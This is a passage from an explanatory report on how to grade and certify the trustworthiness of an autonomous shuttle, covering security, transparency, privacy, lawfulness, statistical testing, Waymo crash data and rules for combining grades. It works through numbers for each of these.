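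The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 combines both ideas in three levels. The "basic" level aims to minimise known basic risks. A review of the technical documentation can be enough, and a scheme may let makers assess themselves. At the "substantial" level, the product must also resist attackers with limited skills and resources, and evaluators look for publicly known vulnerabilities and test the security functions. At the "high" level, the attackers have significant skills and resources and use state-of-the-art methods, so the evaluation includes penetration tests, in which experts try to break in. Buyers can interpret these levels more easily than an EAL because more rigorous checks go with a stronger attacker. If ransom-seeking criminals are a realistic threat to the shuttle, its radio module should have a "high" certificate. That certificate would still cover only the module, not the shared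 password, which is a fault of the operating company.

### Comprehensibility: who can find out what

IEEE 7001 grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for five groups: users, the general public including bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE (2021), an international association of engineers, lists it as an active standard. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft, which they helped to write, in *IEEE P7001*. Assessors check whether a system demonstrably has the property that a level requires. The following table summarizes the levels for two of the groups.

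| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | None |
| 1 | Accessible information on general principles and typical scenarios | A recording of the surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
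| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system would do in a given situation | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Investigators also get tools to visualise the log |

Unlike the investigators' levels, the users' levels are not cumulative. A shuttle whose screen explains each stop ("waiting for a cyclist") could therefore reach level 3 for passengers even if nobody has written a guide for level 1. For people on the pavement, who don't see the screen, level 1 requires that the vehicle be recognisable as autonomous, and higher levels require warnings and information about the data it collects. If the event recorder stores time-stamped camera images, remote commands and brake and steering signals, the shuttle is at level 2 for investigators. Its profile might then be 3 for users, 1 for the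 public and 2 for investigators.

The profile is more informative than a statement of compliance. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so the maker of a shuttle with a good manual and no recorder could claim compliance. Winfield and colleagues call such a bare claim misleading.

They also work through two fictional products. One is a robot teddy bear that has cameras for eyes and talks using a chatbot. It gets levels 1 and 2 for users, 1 for the public and 2 for each of the other groups. The investigators' grade assumes that the maker has added a data recorder, which the original design lacked. The other is a hospital vacuum cleaner, for which they set required levels in advance. Investigators need only level 3 because the cleaner has few behaviours and does not learn. The shuttle should have to reach level 4 for investigators, because it meets far more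 varied situations and relies on a trained neural network to see pedestrians. However, recording why such a network made a decision is still hard.

Published grades for a real robot or vehicle are hard to find. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes a real service robot whose makers used IEEE 7001 to design its transparency features rather than to grade the robot. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, assessed six systems, including a planner for a mobile robot that serves coffee, but they used their own scoresheet. With so few published grades, nobody can yet say whether two independent assessors would give the same vehicle the same levels.

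*Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) suggests that "present or absent" is a less simple test than it sounds. It reports interviews with 22 people who build algorithmic systems. Each saw one of the user levels 1 to 3 and one of two scenarios from the standard, credit scoring or the moderation of online videos. Only four found the level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate at all. A software engineer with 30 years of experience could not say whether a product met level 1, because the description did not state who the users were or how they would best take in information. The scenarios involved no robots, and most participants worked in small European companies, so the study does not predict how a trained assessor would grade a shuttle.

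IEEE 7001 also defines transparency as a transfer of truthful information, but its user levels only describe which kinds of explanation a system offers. Winikoff and colleagues add a question about whether the explanations match the system's real reasons. In their assessment, ChatGPT offered many types of explanation when it recommended activities for tourists, but there was no information on any measures to make these explanations match its actual reasons. In contrast, the coffee robot's log came straight from the planner and was reliable, but developers had to turn it into explanations by hand.

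They propose a test that would suit the shuttle. An assessor looks for two situations in which the system behaves differently, even though everything its explanation cites is present in both. Suppose the shuttle stops for a cyclist when a shadow lies across the road, but drives past the same cyclist when there is no shadow. Then "Waiting for a cyclist" is at most part of the real reason it stopped. A shuttle with such a screen might still be at level 3.

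Accurate records can also be of little use if investigators can't understand them. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), a team of two investigated a staged accident with a wearable robot and found the data from its muscle sensors and control system hard to understand. The paper notes that a real team would normally include a domain expert. Still, the result supports including visualisation tools on the investigators' scale, perhaps earlier than level 5.

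*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) defines another scale for this attribute. Like IEEE 7001, it has levels from 0 to 5, but they grade the system's ability to explain itself. At level 2 the system recognises which of its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. At level 5 it can explain everything it has done, is doing, will do or would do, to every relevant audience. The higher levels so far exist only in conceptual work, some of it with partial prototypes.

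### Privacy: how much a published result reveals

The best-developed numerical measure of privacy is the parameter ε (epsilon) of differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006. Suppose the operator publishes that 40 passengers got off at the hospital before nine o'clock. Someone who already knows about 39 of them can infer that the remaining passenger, Anna, was there too. To prevent this, the operator adds a random number to the count before publishing it.

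The parameter ε limits how much the published result can depend on any one person. Take two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks Anna's record. A method M of producing the result satisfies differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S],

and if the same holds with D and D′ swapped, whoever the person is. For a count, the operator can draw the random number from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, whose average deviation is 1/ε. If ε is 1 and the published count is 41.3, this result is 2.72 times as likely with Anna on board as without her. A snooper who thought the chances were even beforehand can then be at most 73 per cent sure.

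| ε | Largest ratio of probabilities (e^ε) | Snooper's belief, starting from 50 per cent | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | At most 52 per cent | 10 passengers |
| 1 | 2.72 | At most 73 per cent | 1 passenger |
| 5 | 148 | At most 99 per cent | 0.2 passengers |

A smaller ε means better privacy and a less accurate count. The ε values add up when the operator publishes repeatedly about the same people. If Anna has treatment every day for a month and the operator publishes thirty daily counts, each with an ε of 0.1, the total ε is 3 and the snooper's belief can rise to 95 per cent.

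There is also no agreed value of ε at which privacy becomes adequate. The US Census Bureau used a total ε of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, under a slightly relaxed definition of differential privacy. Treated as a simple bound, this value allows a probability ratio of over 300 million. That is a worst case, and the actual risk to a resident was probably much lower, but ε alone does not show this.

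This measure works for statistics about many people and for a machine-learning model trained on their data, but not for images from the camera on the street. To have a small ε, a recorded image would have to look almost the same whether or not Anna was standing at the hospital door, which would make it useless to an investigator who wants to know whom the shuttle hit. ε also usually does not cover the original records that the operator keeps to calculate the count, so a thief who copies them learns everything in them, however small the ε of the published figures.

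The shuttle can therefore have an ε of 1 for each day's passenger count and no meaningful ε for its event recorder. For the recorder, designers need simpler measures, such as how long it keeps images, how many people can open them and how many faces the blurring software misses. If 2,000 people walk past in a day and the software blurs 99 per cent of their faces, 20 people a day remain recognisable. No generally accepted scale turns such figures into levels. The IEEE 7001 levels for bystanders come closest, but they concern what the public learns about the recording, and a clear notice on the vehicle does not reduce the number of recognisable faces.

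### Lawfulness: violation and degree

In law, a vehicle either exceeds the speed limit or does not. This lets everyone know the rule beforehand and makes it the same for all. But a yes-or-no record does not distinguish a shuttle that once drove 1 km/h too fast from one that raced past the hospital. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that such a record leaves no room for reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding the limit to avoid an obstacle. Some rules are also hard to state as a simple threshold. For example, how fast a vehicle must drive to avoid holding up traffic depends on the traffic.

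Engineers can measure degrees of compliance with signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) also uses "since", which helps with rules that refer to the past. Engineers can calculate a number called robustness for any statement and any recorded drive. According to *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), a large positive value means that the vehicle complied by a wide margin, a negative value means a violation, and a value near zero means a borderline case.

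Suppose the limit outside the hospital is 15 km/h. At each moment, the robustness of "speed is at most 15" is 15 minus the speed. "Always" takes the smallest of these values over the whole drive, and "eventually" takes the largest. The shuttle makes two drives, normally travelling at 13 km/h. On the first, it speeds up to 19 km/h for two seconds to clear the way for an ambulance, and on the second, it drives at 16 km/h for a minute for no reason. The results below exclude the moments of speeding up and slowing down.

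| Drive | "Always at most 15" | "Never above 15 for more than three seconds" |
|---|---|---|
| 19 km/h for two seconds, for the ambulance | −4 | +2 |
| 16 km/h for one minute, for no reason | −1 | −1 |

The value for "always at most 15" measures how far the shuttle exceeded the limit but not for how long, so the ambulance drive scores worse. To account for duration, the engineer rewrites the rule: at every moment, the speed must be at most 15 at some point in the next three seconds. Every such window in the ambulance drive contains a moment at 13 km/h, so that drive now gets +2 and ranks higher. The order of the two drives depends on which formula the engineer picks. The second formula also allows the shuttle three seconds of speeding, which no legislator allowed. Neither formula includes the ambulance, which a court would probably care about most.

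Combining rules is also difficult because "and" takes the smaller of two values, so the result can depend on the units. If the shuttle drives 1 km/h too fast and passes a cyclist at 1 metre where the rule requires 1.5, the values are −1 and −0.5, and the speeding determines the result. In metres per second, the value for speeding is −0.28, and the passing distance determines the result. Engineers therefore have to put the quantities on a common scale first, which means deciding how much speeding is as bad as passing half a metre too close.

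The calculation also needs an exact rule, but Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that traffic rules are full of exceptions and sometimes conflict. The UK Highway Code tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether the shuttle complies depends on what the other driver does, so a formula has to include an assumption about that driver's behaviour, and the robustness value is only as reliable as that assumption. Other legal duties, such as having an operating permit, have no useful degrees because the shuttle either meets them or does not.

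It is sensible to record both whether the shuttle broke a rule, which is a legal question with a yes-or-no answer, and its robustness, which helps engineers find near misses and sort violations by seriousness.

### What a 2 means

The same number can mean quite different things on these scales, as the number 2 shows.

| Scale | What a 2 means for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | The remote link withstands a deliberate attacker with simple means |
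| Common Criteria | Evaluators have tested the radio module with some knowledge of its internal design |
| IEEE 7001, users | Passengers can learn about the shuttle from interactive training material |
| IEEE 7001, investigators | The recorder logs sensor inputs, commands and actuator outputs |
| Self-explainability | The shuttle notices when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it |
| ε | A published count can change the odds that Anna was on board by a factor of up to 7.4 |
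| Robustness of a speed rule | The shuttle always stays at least 2 km/h below the limit |

The scales measure the strength of an attacker, the rigour of an evaluation, the information people receive, the information that leaks out and the distance from a legal limit. Their directions differ, because a higher ε means weaker privacy. Their steps are not comparable either. One SIL step always means a tenfold change in the permitted failure rate, but nobody has shown that moving from a manual to a training simulation is worth as much as moving from resisting a student to resisting a criminal gang. Recording the speed margin in metres per second would also change an average of the numbers, although the shuttle would drive the same way.

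A shuttle with a 3 for security and a 3 for comprehensibility is therefore not equally trustworthy in both respects. It may be more than secure enough for its route and still leave an investigator unable to find out why it made a fatal decision. It makes sense to compare grades only within one scale, the achieved grade against the required one. Anyone who uses the same grades for several attributes, like the letters in the German specification VDE SPEC 90012, must first decide what each grade requires for each attribute, and should publish those requirements with the grades.

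## How much evidence a grade needs

Once an authority has published what a safety grade of 3 requires, the shuttle's maker has to show that the vehicle meets it. The maker can present records of how carefully its engineers worked, or it can test the finished shuttle and count the failures. Certifiers usually want both, because nobody can calculate a failure rate from records of careful work, and no practical amount of testing can show that a shuttle meets the strictest grades.

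### Rigour in development

IEC 61508 and similar standards tie each level to development methods such as code reviews, and an assessor checks whether the engineers used them. No formula converts completed reviews into a failure rate, so the argument that a system meets its level depends on experience with earlier products built the same way.

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that this experience is a poor guide to machine learning. The author of an ordinary program writes down what he knows, takes responsibility for it, and can sometimes prove it correct. A neural network is produced by optimising millions of parameters, and a slightly different starting point can produce a very different network. It may handle three or four inputs well and fail on another that lies among them. Nessler and colleagues conclude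 that only random tests can establish how well it works, much as only trials can establish whether a drug works.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, blame machine learning less. They adopt an analogy from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which rigour gives engineers a strong prior belief that a system is safe, and tests then confirm or refute it. They attribute much of the difficulty to the open road, where even a shuttle with entirely hand-written software could meet a situation that nobody had thought of.

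### The arithmetic of failure-free tests

Suppose the shuttle may fail to stop for a pedestrian in at most one encounter in a thousand. If it fails with probability p, and the encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The authority wants a shuttle at the limit to have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

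n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. For p = 0.001 the exact result is 2,994.2, so the shuttle needs 2,995 encounters without failure.

A shuttle whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass at most one time in twenty, but this does not mean that a shuttle that passes is 95 per cent likely to be good enough. A good shuttle may also fail the test. One that fails only once in 10,000 encounters, ten times better than required, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995. If the authority allows one failure, it needs about 4,740 encounters to be equally strict.

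For a function in constant use, the evidence is counted in hours instead of encounters, and the number of hours needed is three divided by the tolerated failures per hour. The last column assumes 1,000 shuttles that each run 3,650 hours a year.

| Tolerated rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 30 days |
| One in 1 million hours | 3 million | 10 months |
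| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 8 years |
| One in 100 million hours | 300 million | 82 years |

The last row is the ISO 26262 limit for dangerous hardware failures at ASIL D, the level that the shuttle's emergency brake needs. Nobody can test this directly, because the software would change many times in 82 years and the operator would have to run 1,000 shuttles on the road before knowing whether even one should be allowed there.

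Simulation makes it easy to add test miles, and it exposes a bad system quickly. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated test runs of the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver, so a short test is enough to reject the program. Accepting a very good program would still take 300 million simulated hours if the simulator produced rare events as often as the real world does. The test also gave the planner perfect information about surrounding objects, so it could not reveal a camera that misses people in dark coats.

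Rigorous development can make up for some of the missing hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shuttle's true failure rate is either 1 in 10,000 encounters, which is acceptable, or 1 in 500, which is not. An assessor is 90 per cent sure that a carefully developed shuttle has the acceptable rate, but only 20 per cent sure of a carelessly developed one. Both shuttles then pass 1,000 encounters without a failure. By Bayes' rule, her confidence rises to 98 per cent for the first shuttle but only to 63 per cent for the second. The weak point is the initial 90 per cent, which is hard to justify for a new technology because there are few earlier products to base it on.

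### TÜV AUSTRIA's functional trustworthiness

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper by Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), describes an audit method that TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has built around tests on random samples. Its concept of "functional trustworthiness" has three elements: a statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on the risk, and a statistical test on independent random samples from that domain.

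The domain definition describes the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs, such as image resolution, and a procedure for drawing random samples. The sampling procedure can change what a result means. In the white paper's example, an AI system looks for scratches on metal parts, 80 per cent of them blue and 20 per cent red. With a simple random sample, the system can score 80 per cent by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the sample contains equal numbers of both colours, a score of 80 per cent means that the system judges at least 60 per cent of the red parts correctly. Pedestrians at dusk might be a similar minority in the shuttle's domain.

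The minimum requirements come from the risk analysis. Nessler and colleagues explain that the analyst sets a target for the likelihood of a failure, which the network has to meet, whereas in ordinary engineering she takes that likelihood as given.

The sample must then be large enough. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that must be right in more than 90 per cent of cases and gets 94 per cent of its test cases right. With 100 test cases, a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent would do at least this well 11.7 per cent of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With 200 cases, that probability falls to 3.2 per cent and the system passes.

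Testing for several requirements takes more trials. If the shuttle's network has to meet ten of them, and each test lets a bad network through 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one wrong pass can reach 40 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent among the ten tests. Each test of a one-in-a-thousand limit then needs 5,296 failure-free trials instead of 2,995. Nessler and colleagues say a large testing effort is inevitable for many applications. They allow testers to draw more samples from critical situations and to use some synthetic ones, if a precise mathematical argument supports it.

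TÜV AUSTRIA published its catalogue in 2021, and its auditors have examined several systems already in production. The white paper lists typical mistakes, such as training and testing a system only on data from German-speaking countries although it was intended for all of Europe. Some developers used image filters to simulate difficult operating conditions, so the system was never trained or tested on the real ones. Others put images from one video sequence into both the training and test data, which lets a network score well by memorizing the scene. Test sets were also too small, and some developers skipped the statistical test or did it incorrectly.

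These findings are a selection from the organisations that run the audits, so they are good evidence of what goes wrong but not of how often. The certificate also has less legal weight than its name suggests. Schweighofer and colleagues state that the method is not part of an accredited scheme and does not replace the assessment that the AI Act requires, although they expect it to meet the coming standards.

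The method is still better than a file of development records, because an outsider can repeat the test. Its weakest step is defining the domain in words, since two informed readers may disagree about whether "light rain" describes the weather on a particular afternoon. The white paper therefore appeals to an "average informed user", by analogy with the average consumer in product liability law. The method is also limited by the same arithmetic, so it can support a claim of one miss in a thousand encounters, but not a claim of one failure in 100 million hours.

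### An undefined confidence value

Putzer and Wozniak's lifecycle requires a confidence level, λ_AI, for every AI component. Once the network is finished, system engineers are to compare its λ_AI with the level needed for the requirement and its TPL. The name refers to λ, the failure rate of a hardware part in ISO 26262. Putzer and Wozniak call the two conceptually similar but say that λ_AI must be calculated differently, and they leave both its definition and the calculation method to later papers.

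The missing definition matters because the analogy with hardware is imperfect. A manufacturer can estimate a relay's λ from thousands of identical relays, but a network, like other software, does not wear out, and its failure rate depends on how often it meets the inputs that it gets wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shuttle's network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 50 at dusk. If 10 per cent of encounters happen at dusk, it misses 2.9 in 1,000 overall. If that share rises to 40 per cent in December, the same network misses 8.6 in 1,000.

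A usable λ_AI would therefore need to be given with its unit (failures per hour, per image or per encounter), the domain it applies to, and the amount of testing behind it. TÜV AUSTRIA's three elements would supply most of this. But there would still be no rule for deciding which λ_AI satisfies which TPL, or for combining λ_AI with the brake hardware's λ into one figure for the shuttle.

### What a driverless fleet can show

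The largest body of test evidence for any autonomous road vehicle comes from Waymo, the US robotaxi company. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published an independent comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in four cities. Researchers counted 64 crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. According to the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag, the human baseline was 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles.

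| Comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS: police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–76% |
| Waymo: crashes with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo: crashes with serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are approximate. I calculated them from the crash counts with a Poisson model, the usual method for rare events, and treated the human rate as exactly known. They therefore account for chance but not for errors in the comparison, which could be larger. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, whereas robotaxi companies had to report even scrapes until a rule change in 2025. IIHS researchers read the reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo instead assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported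 and raises the human injury rate accordingly. Without this correction, its 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent.

The human baseline also includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that added a tougher baseline of recent cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than this baseline, so the age of the human-driven cars is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

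These data strongly support a safety grade that requires fewer injuries than average human drivers cause on the same streets, but they are not enough to show that the cars meet the strictest integrity levels. Waymo's serious-injury figures imply about three such crashes. Assuming its cars average 15 miles an hour, they have driven for 18 million hours, and three crashes in that time are compatible with a true rate of up to 4 per 10 million hours, about forty times the ASIL D limit. The comparison is loose because the crash rate can overstate the rate of dangerous system failures, since other drivers cause many of these crashes, and can also understate it, since a failure such as losing the brakes on an empty road causes no crash.

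The evidence also arrives only after the vehicles are in service. Waymo decides whether its cars are "safe enough" before it releases each software version and uses the crash data only as a later check. This check is not available for Waymo's competitors. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but neither company published its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate.

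Crash statistics don't support any grade for security, privacy or comprehensibility. A fleet with a weak radio link can still drive many miles without a crash if nobody has attacked it yet.

### Where the evidence stops applying

Averages can hide differences between places. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent below it in San Francisco and 4 per cent above it in Austin. The Austin figure rests on only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had about two crashes in that distance at their average rate for the four cities, so one crash more or less changes the result by almost half. This is too little data to show whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers in Austin.

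A large sample can mislead if its members are not independent. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a network that looked for pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its developers split the images at random, so X-rays of the same patients ended up in both the training and validation data, and the network could recognise the patient instead of the disease. In a later version they kept each patient's images in only one of the two sets, and the network performed worse. The shuttle's maker could make a similar mistake on a three-kilometre route. If the same 40 commuters cross in front of the shuttle every morning, 2,995 encounters amount to far fewer than 2,995 independent trials.

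Software updates are a harder problem, because they change what the maker tested. Schweighofer and colleagues argue that, strictly, a test result holds only for the exact parameters of the tested network, so retraining voids it. Repeating the test after each update does not solve the problem, because a network at the limit passes 5 per cent of the time. A maker that submits 14 such versions, each with a fresh sample, has about an even chance that at least one passes. Fixed sequence testing keeps the overall error at 5 per cent by testing updates in order, but the sequence ends permanently when an update fails. The fallback procedure avoids this by giving each update a share of the 5 per cent in advance, so each test needs a larger sample. Reusing the old test data would save money, but Nessler and colleagues warn that nobody could rule out that information from the fixed test set had leaked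 into training.

Earlier software drove most of Waymo's 271.3 million miles, but the strict view goes too far in discounting them entirely. An update usually changes a small part of a system, and the company's record shows something about how well it checks its releases. But an update can also put the same mistake into every car overnight. It is more reasonable to treat the old mileage as a reason for confidence in the new version, as Nolte and colleagues treat rigour, and to release that version to a few vehicles first.

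No amount of testing inside the operational design domain supports a grade outside it. Waymo notes that its cities get no appreciable snow, and both comparisons leave out human driving on freeways. Schweighofer and colleagues show mathematically that when conditions change, a network's average error can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event. If a tenth of the shuttle's images show snow and the rest are as before, this distance is at most 0.1. A network that was wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases could then be wrong in about 10 per cent, so the limit is too loose to serve as a safety guarantee.

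The shuttle therefore has to detect when it has left its domain. TÜV AUSTRIA requires developers to list abnormal situations, collect test data for each one, measure how reliably the system detects them and provide a fallback. These measures cover only the listed situations. For the rest, Nolte and colleagues call for monitoring in the field and a fresh assessment whenever events contradict an assumption made during development. In severe cases, they would ground the whole fleet until the developers have dealt with the problem.

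## Combining grades into one trustworthiness class

Tests and audits give the shuttle a separate grade for each attribute. A hospital that wants to buy it may prefer one trustworthiness class, a single grade for the whole vehicle. The alternative is a trustworthiness profile, which shows the attribute grades side by side. Several rules can be used to combine the grades into a class, and different rules can rank two vehicles differently. The invented grades below, from A (best) to G (worst), are for the shuttle and a rival model for the same route.

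| Attribute | Shuttle | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A | B |
| Security | D | C |
| Privacy | C | C |
| Lawfulness | B | B |
| Comprehensibility | B | B |
| Function | A | B |

The shuttle brakes very well and is nearly always on time, but its remote operators share one password. Its rival gives each operator a separate account but drives slightly worse.

### Averages

*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out VDE SPEC 90012, the German specification that uses these letters. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general concern such as privacy, and its criteria are the parts of that concern, such as the protection of personal data. An indicator is a question about the product, and the observables are the possible answers, each with a letter. For example, one question is whether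 the developers documented where their data came from. The answer is graded A for detailed, structured datasheets and G for no documentation.

To combine the grades, an assessor converts each letter to a score, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. The assessor averages the indicator scores for each criterion and rounds the result, then averages the criterion scores for each value and rounds again. In the specification's example, indicators graded A and B give (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, which rounds to 1, so the criterion gets a B.

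The instruction to round "to the next integer" could mean ordinary rounding, which turns 0.5 into 1 and 0.33 into 0, or rounding up, which turns both into 1. The example fits either reading, but a criterion with two As and a B averages 0.33, so it gets an A under ordinary rounding and a B under rounding up. The text also uses the phrase "rounded average", which suggests ordinary rounding. Rounding twice also distorts the result. If a value has two criteria with two indicators each, and the four indicators are one B and three As, the value gets a B. A single average over all four would be 0.25, which ordinary rounding turns into an A.

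Some indicators override the average. A negative anchor indicator describes a necessary condition, and a G there gives the whole criterion a G. A positive anchor indicator describes a sufficient condition, and an A there gives the criterion an A. If the two conflict, the criterion gets a G because the assessor checks negative anchors first and stops after finding a G. When a product contains several sub-systems, the indicator gets the lowest grade among them. If the training data is well documented for a shuttle's pedestrian detector but undocumented for its face-blurring network, the indicator gets a G.

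Apart from these exceptions, averaging can hide a very bad grade among good ones. The reliability value has two criteria, one for design and one for operation. One of the eight design indicators covers protection against attacks. Suppose a shuttle has no such protection and gets a G there, but an A for everything else. If this indicator is not an anchor, the design criterion averages 6 / 8 = 0.75, which rounds to 1. With an A for operation, the value averages 0.5, which also rounds to 1. The shuttle therefore gets a B for reliability despite having no defence against hackers. Protection against attacks counts for a sixteenth of the value, as much as whether customers know how long they will receive security updates. These weights depend on how many indicators are on the list.

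Averaging weakens even the effect of an anchor. Privacy has three criteria, which cover data-processing procedures, protection of personal data, and consent and information. If an anchor sets the protection criterion to G and the other two get As, the average is 2, so a product that fails to protect personal data gets a C for privacy.

VDE SPEC 90012 yields five ratings, for transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability, but no overall class. It leaves minimum grades to buyers and authorities. Anyone who wants a single class for the shuttle has to average once more. The shuttle's six scores add up to 7, an average of 1.17, and the rival's add up to 8, an average of 1.33. Both vehicles get a B under ordinary rounding and a C if the assessor always rounds up. The shuttle has a slightly better average before rounding, and its shared password has no visible effect on the class.

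### The weakest dimension

A second rule gives the whole system the worst of its individual grades, so the shuttle gets a D and the rival a C, which reverses their order.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) uses a version of this rule for robots and other machines that act physically. It defines six levels, each of which includes the requirements of the levels below it.

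| Level | What the evidence supports | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| T0, none | No substantiated claim | A demonstration video that leaves out how often somebody intervened |
| T1, constrained | Predefined behaviour within physical limits, under constant supervision | Walking pace on a fenced track, with an attendant at the emergency stop |
| T2, partial | Selected skills, with monitoring and timely human help | The shuttle keeps its lane, and an attendant handles anything unusual |
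| T3, conditional | A complete task under validated conditions, including requests for help in good time | The whole route by day, with calls to the remote operator |
| T4, high | Several tasks or combinations of skills, and foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help | The shuttle parks itself safely when the radio link fails |
| T5, sustained | A claim that stays justified while the system and its conditions change | The operator adds a second route after a fresh assessment |

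Assessors consider five dimensions: capability, safety and residual risk, system assurance (sensors, controls, hardware protection and fallbacks), evidence, and governance during use. A system's level cannot exceed the lowest level supported by any of its safety-critical dimensions. For example, if the shared password leaves the shuttle's system assurance at T2, the shuttle can reach T2 at most, even if the other four dimensions would support T4.

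Like any achieved grade, the level applies only to a stated system, task and environment. The shuttle can lose it if evidence expires, monitoring fails or an incident remains unresolved.

Yang and colleagues state that the hierarchy is not a certification scheme. Standards for each field would have to supply the thresholds, the acceptable risk and the evidence required. Until they do, two assessors could disagree about whether a dimension is at T2 or T3, with no rule to settle it. The paper also calls all five dimensions jointly necessary but does not list which are safety-critical, although the cap depends on that list.

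The weakest-dimension rule prevents a maker from compensating for poor security with punctuality. However, it ignores every grade except the lowest, so a shuttle with a D in all six attributes gets the same class as one with a single D. The rule is also sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a shuttle deserves a B for every attribute, and an assessor grades each one too low with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others. The probability that the class is too low is then 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. The rule also works only if somebody has made the letters comparable across attributes.

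### Attributes that interact

An average counts each attribute separately, regardless of the others. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, a paper from the French research programme Confiance.ai, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) call this a major limitation because criteria often interact. For example, good brakes add less to a shuttle's trustworthiness if a stranger can take it over by radio. The researchers first convert every grade into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the system fully satisfies the criterion. To account for interactions, they suggest combining these numbers with the Choquet integral, a step they described as work in progress.

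For simplicity, this example uses only two attributes, safety and security. If the steps between letters are equal, an A becomes 1, a B 0.83, a C 0.67, a D 0.5 and a G 0. The shuttle scores 1 for safety and 0.5 for security, and the rival scores 0.83 and 0.67. The plain average is 0.75 for both vehicles.

The Choquet integral needs a weight for every combination of attributes as well as for each attribute alone. Suppose that the hospital's managers would give 0.4 to a shuttle with perfect safety and no security, and 0.2 to one with perfect security and no safety. Perfection in both earns 1. The two single weights add up to only 0.6, so the remaining 0.4 rewards having both. The level that both attributes reach counts in full, and the surplus of the better attribute counts only at that attribute's own weight:

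Shuttle: 0.5 × 1 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.70

Rival: 0.67 × 1 + (0.83 − 0.67) × 0.4 = 0.73

The rival with the more balanced grades ranks higher. If each of the two attributes alone had a weight of 0.5, the result would be the plain average of their grades, and if those weights were 0, it would be the lower grade.

The weights can also correct double counting. Encrypting the event recorder's images improves both security and privacy, so an average counts the same measure twice. If security alone and privacy alone each have a weight of 0.7, a perfect grade in one contributes 0.7, and a perfect grade in the other adds only 0.3.

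This flexibility requires many weights. Six attributes form 64 combinations, and only the empty and complete ones have fixed weights, 0 and 1, so somebody has to choose the other 62. Allowing interactions only between pairs reduces that number to 20, but few hospital managers could explain even 20 weights to a passenger.

### Grades that show ignorance

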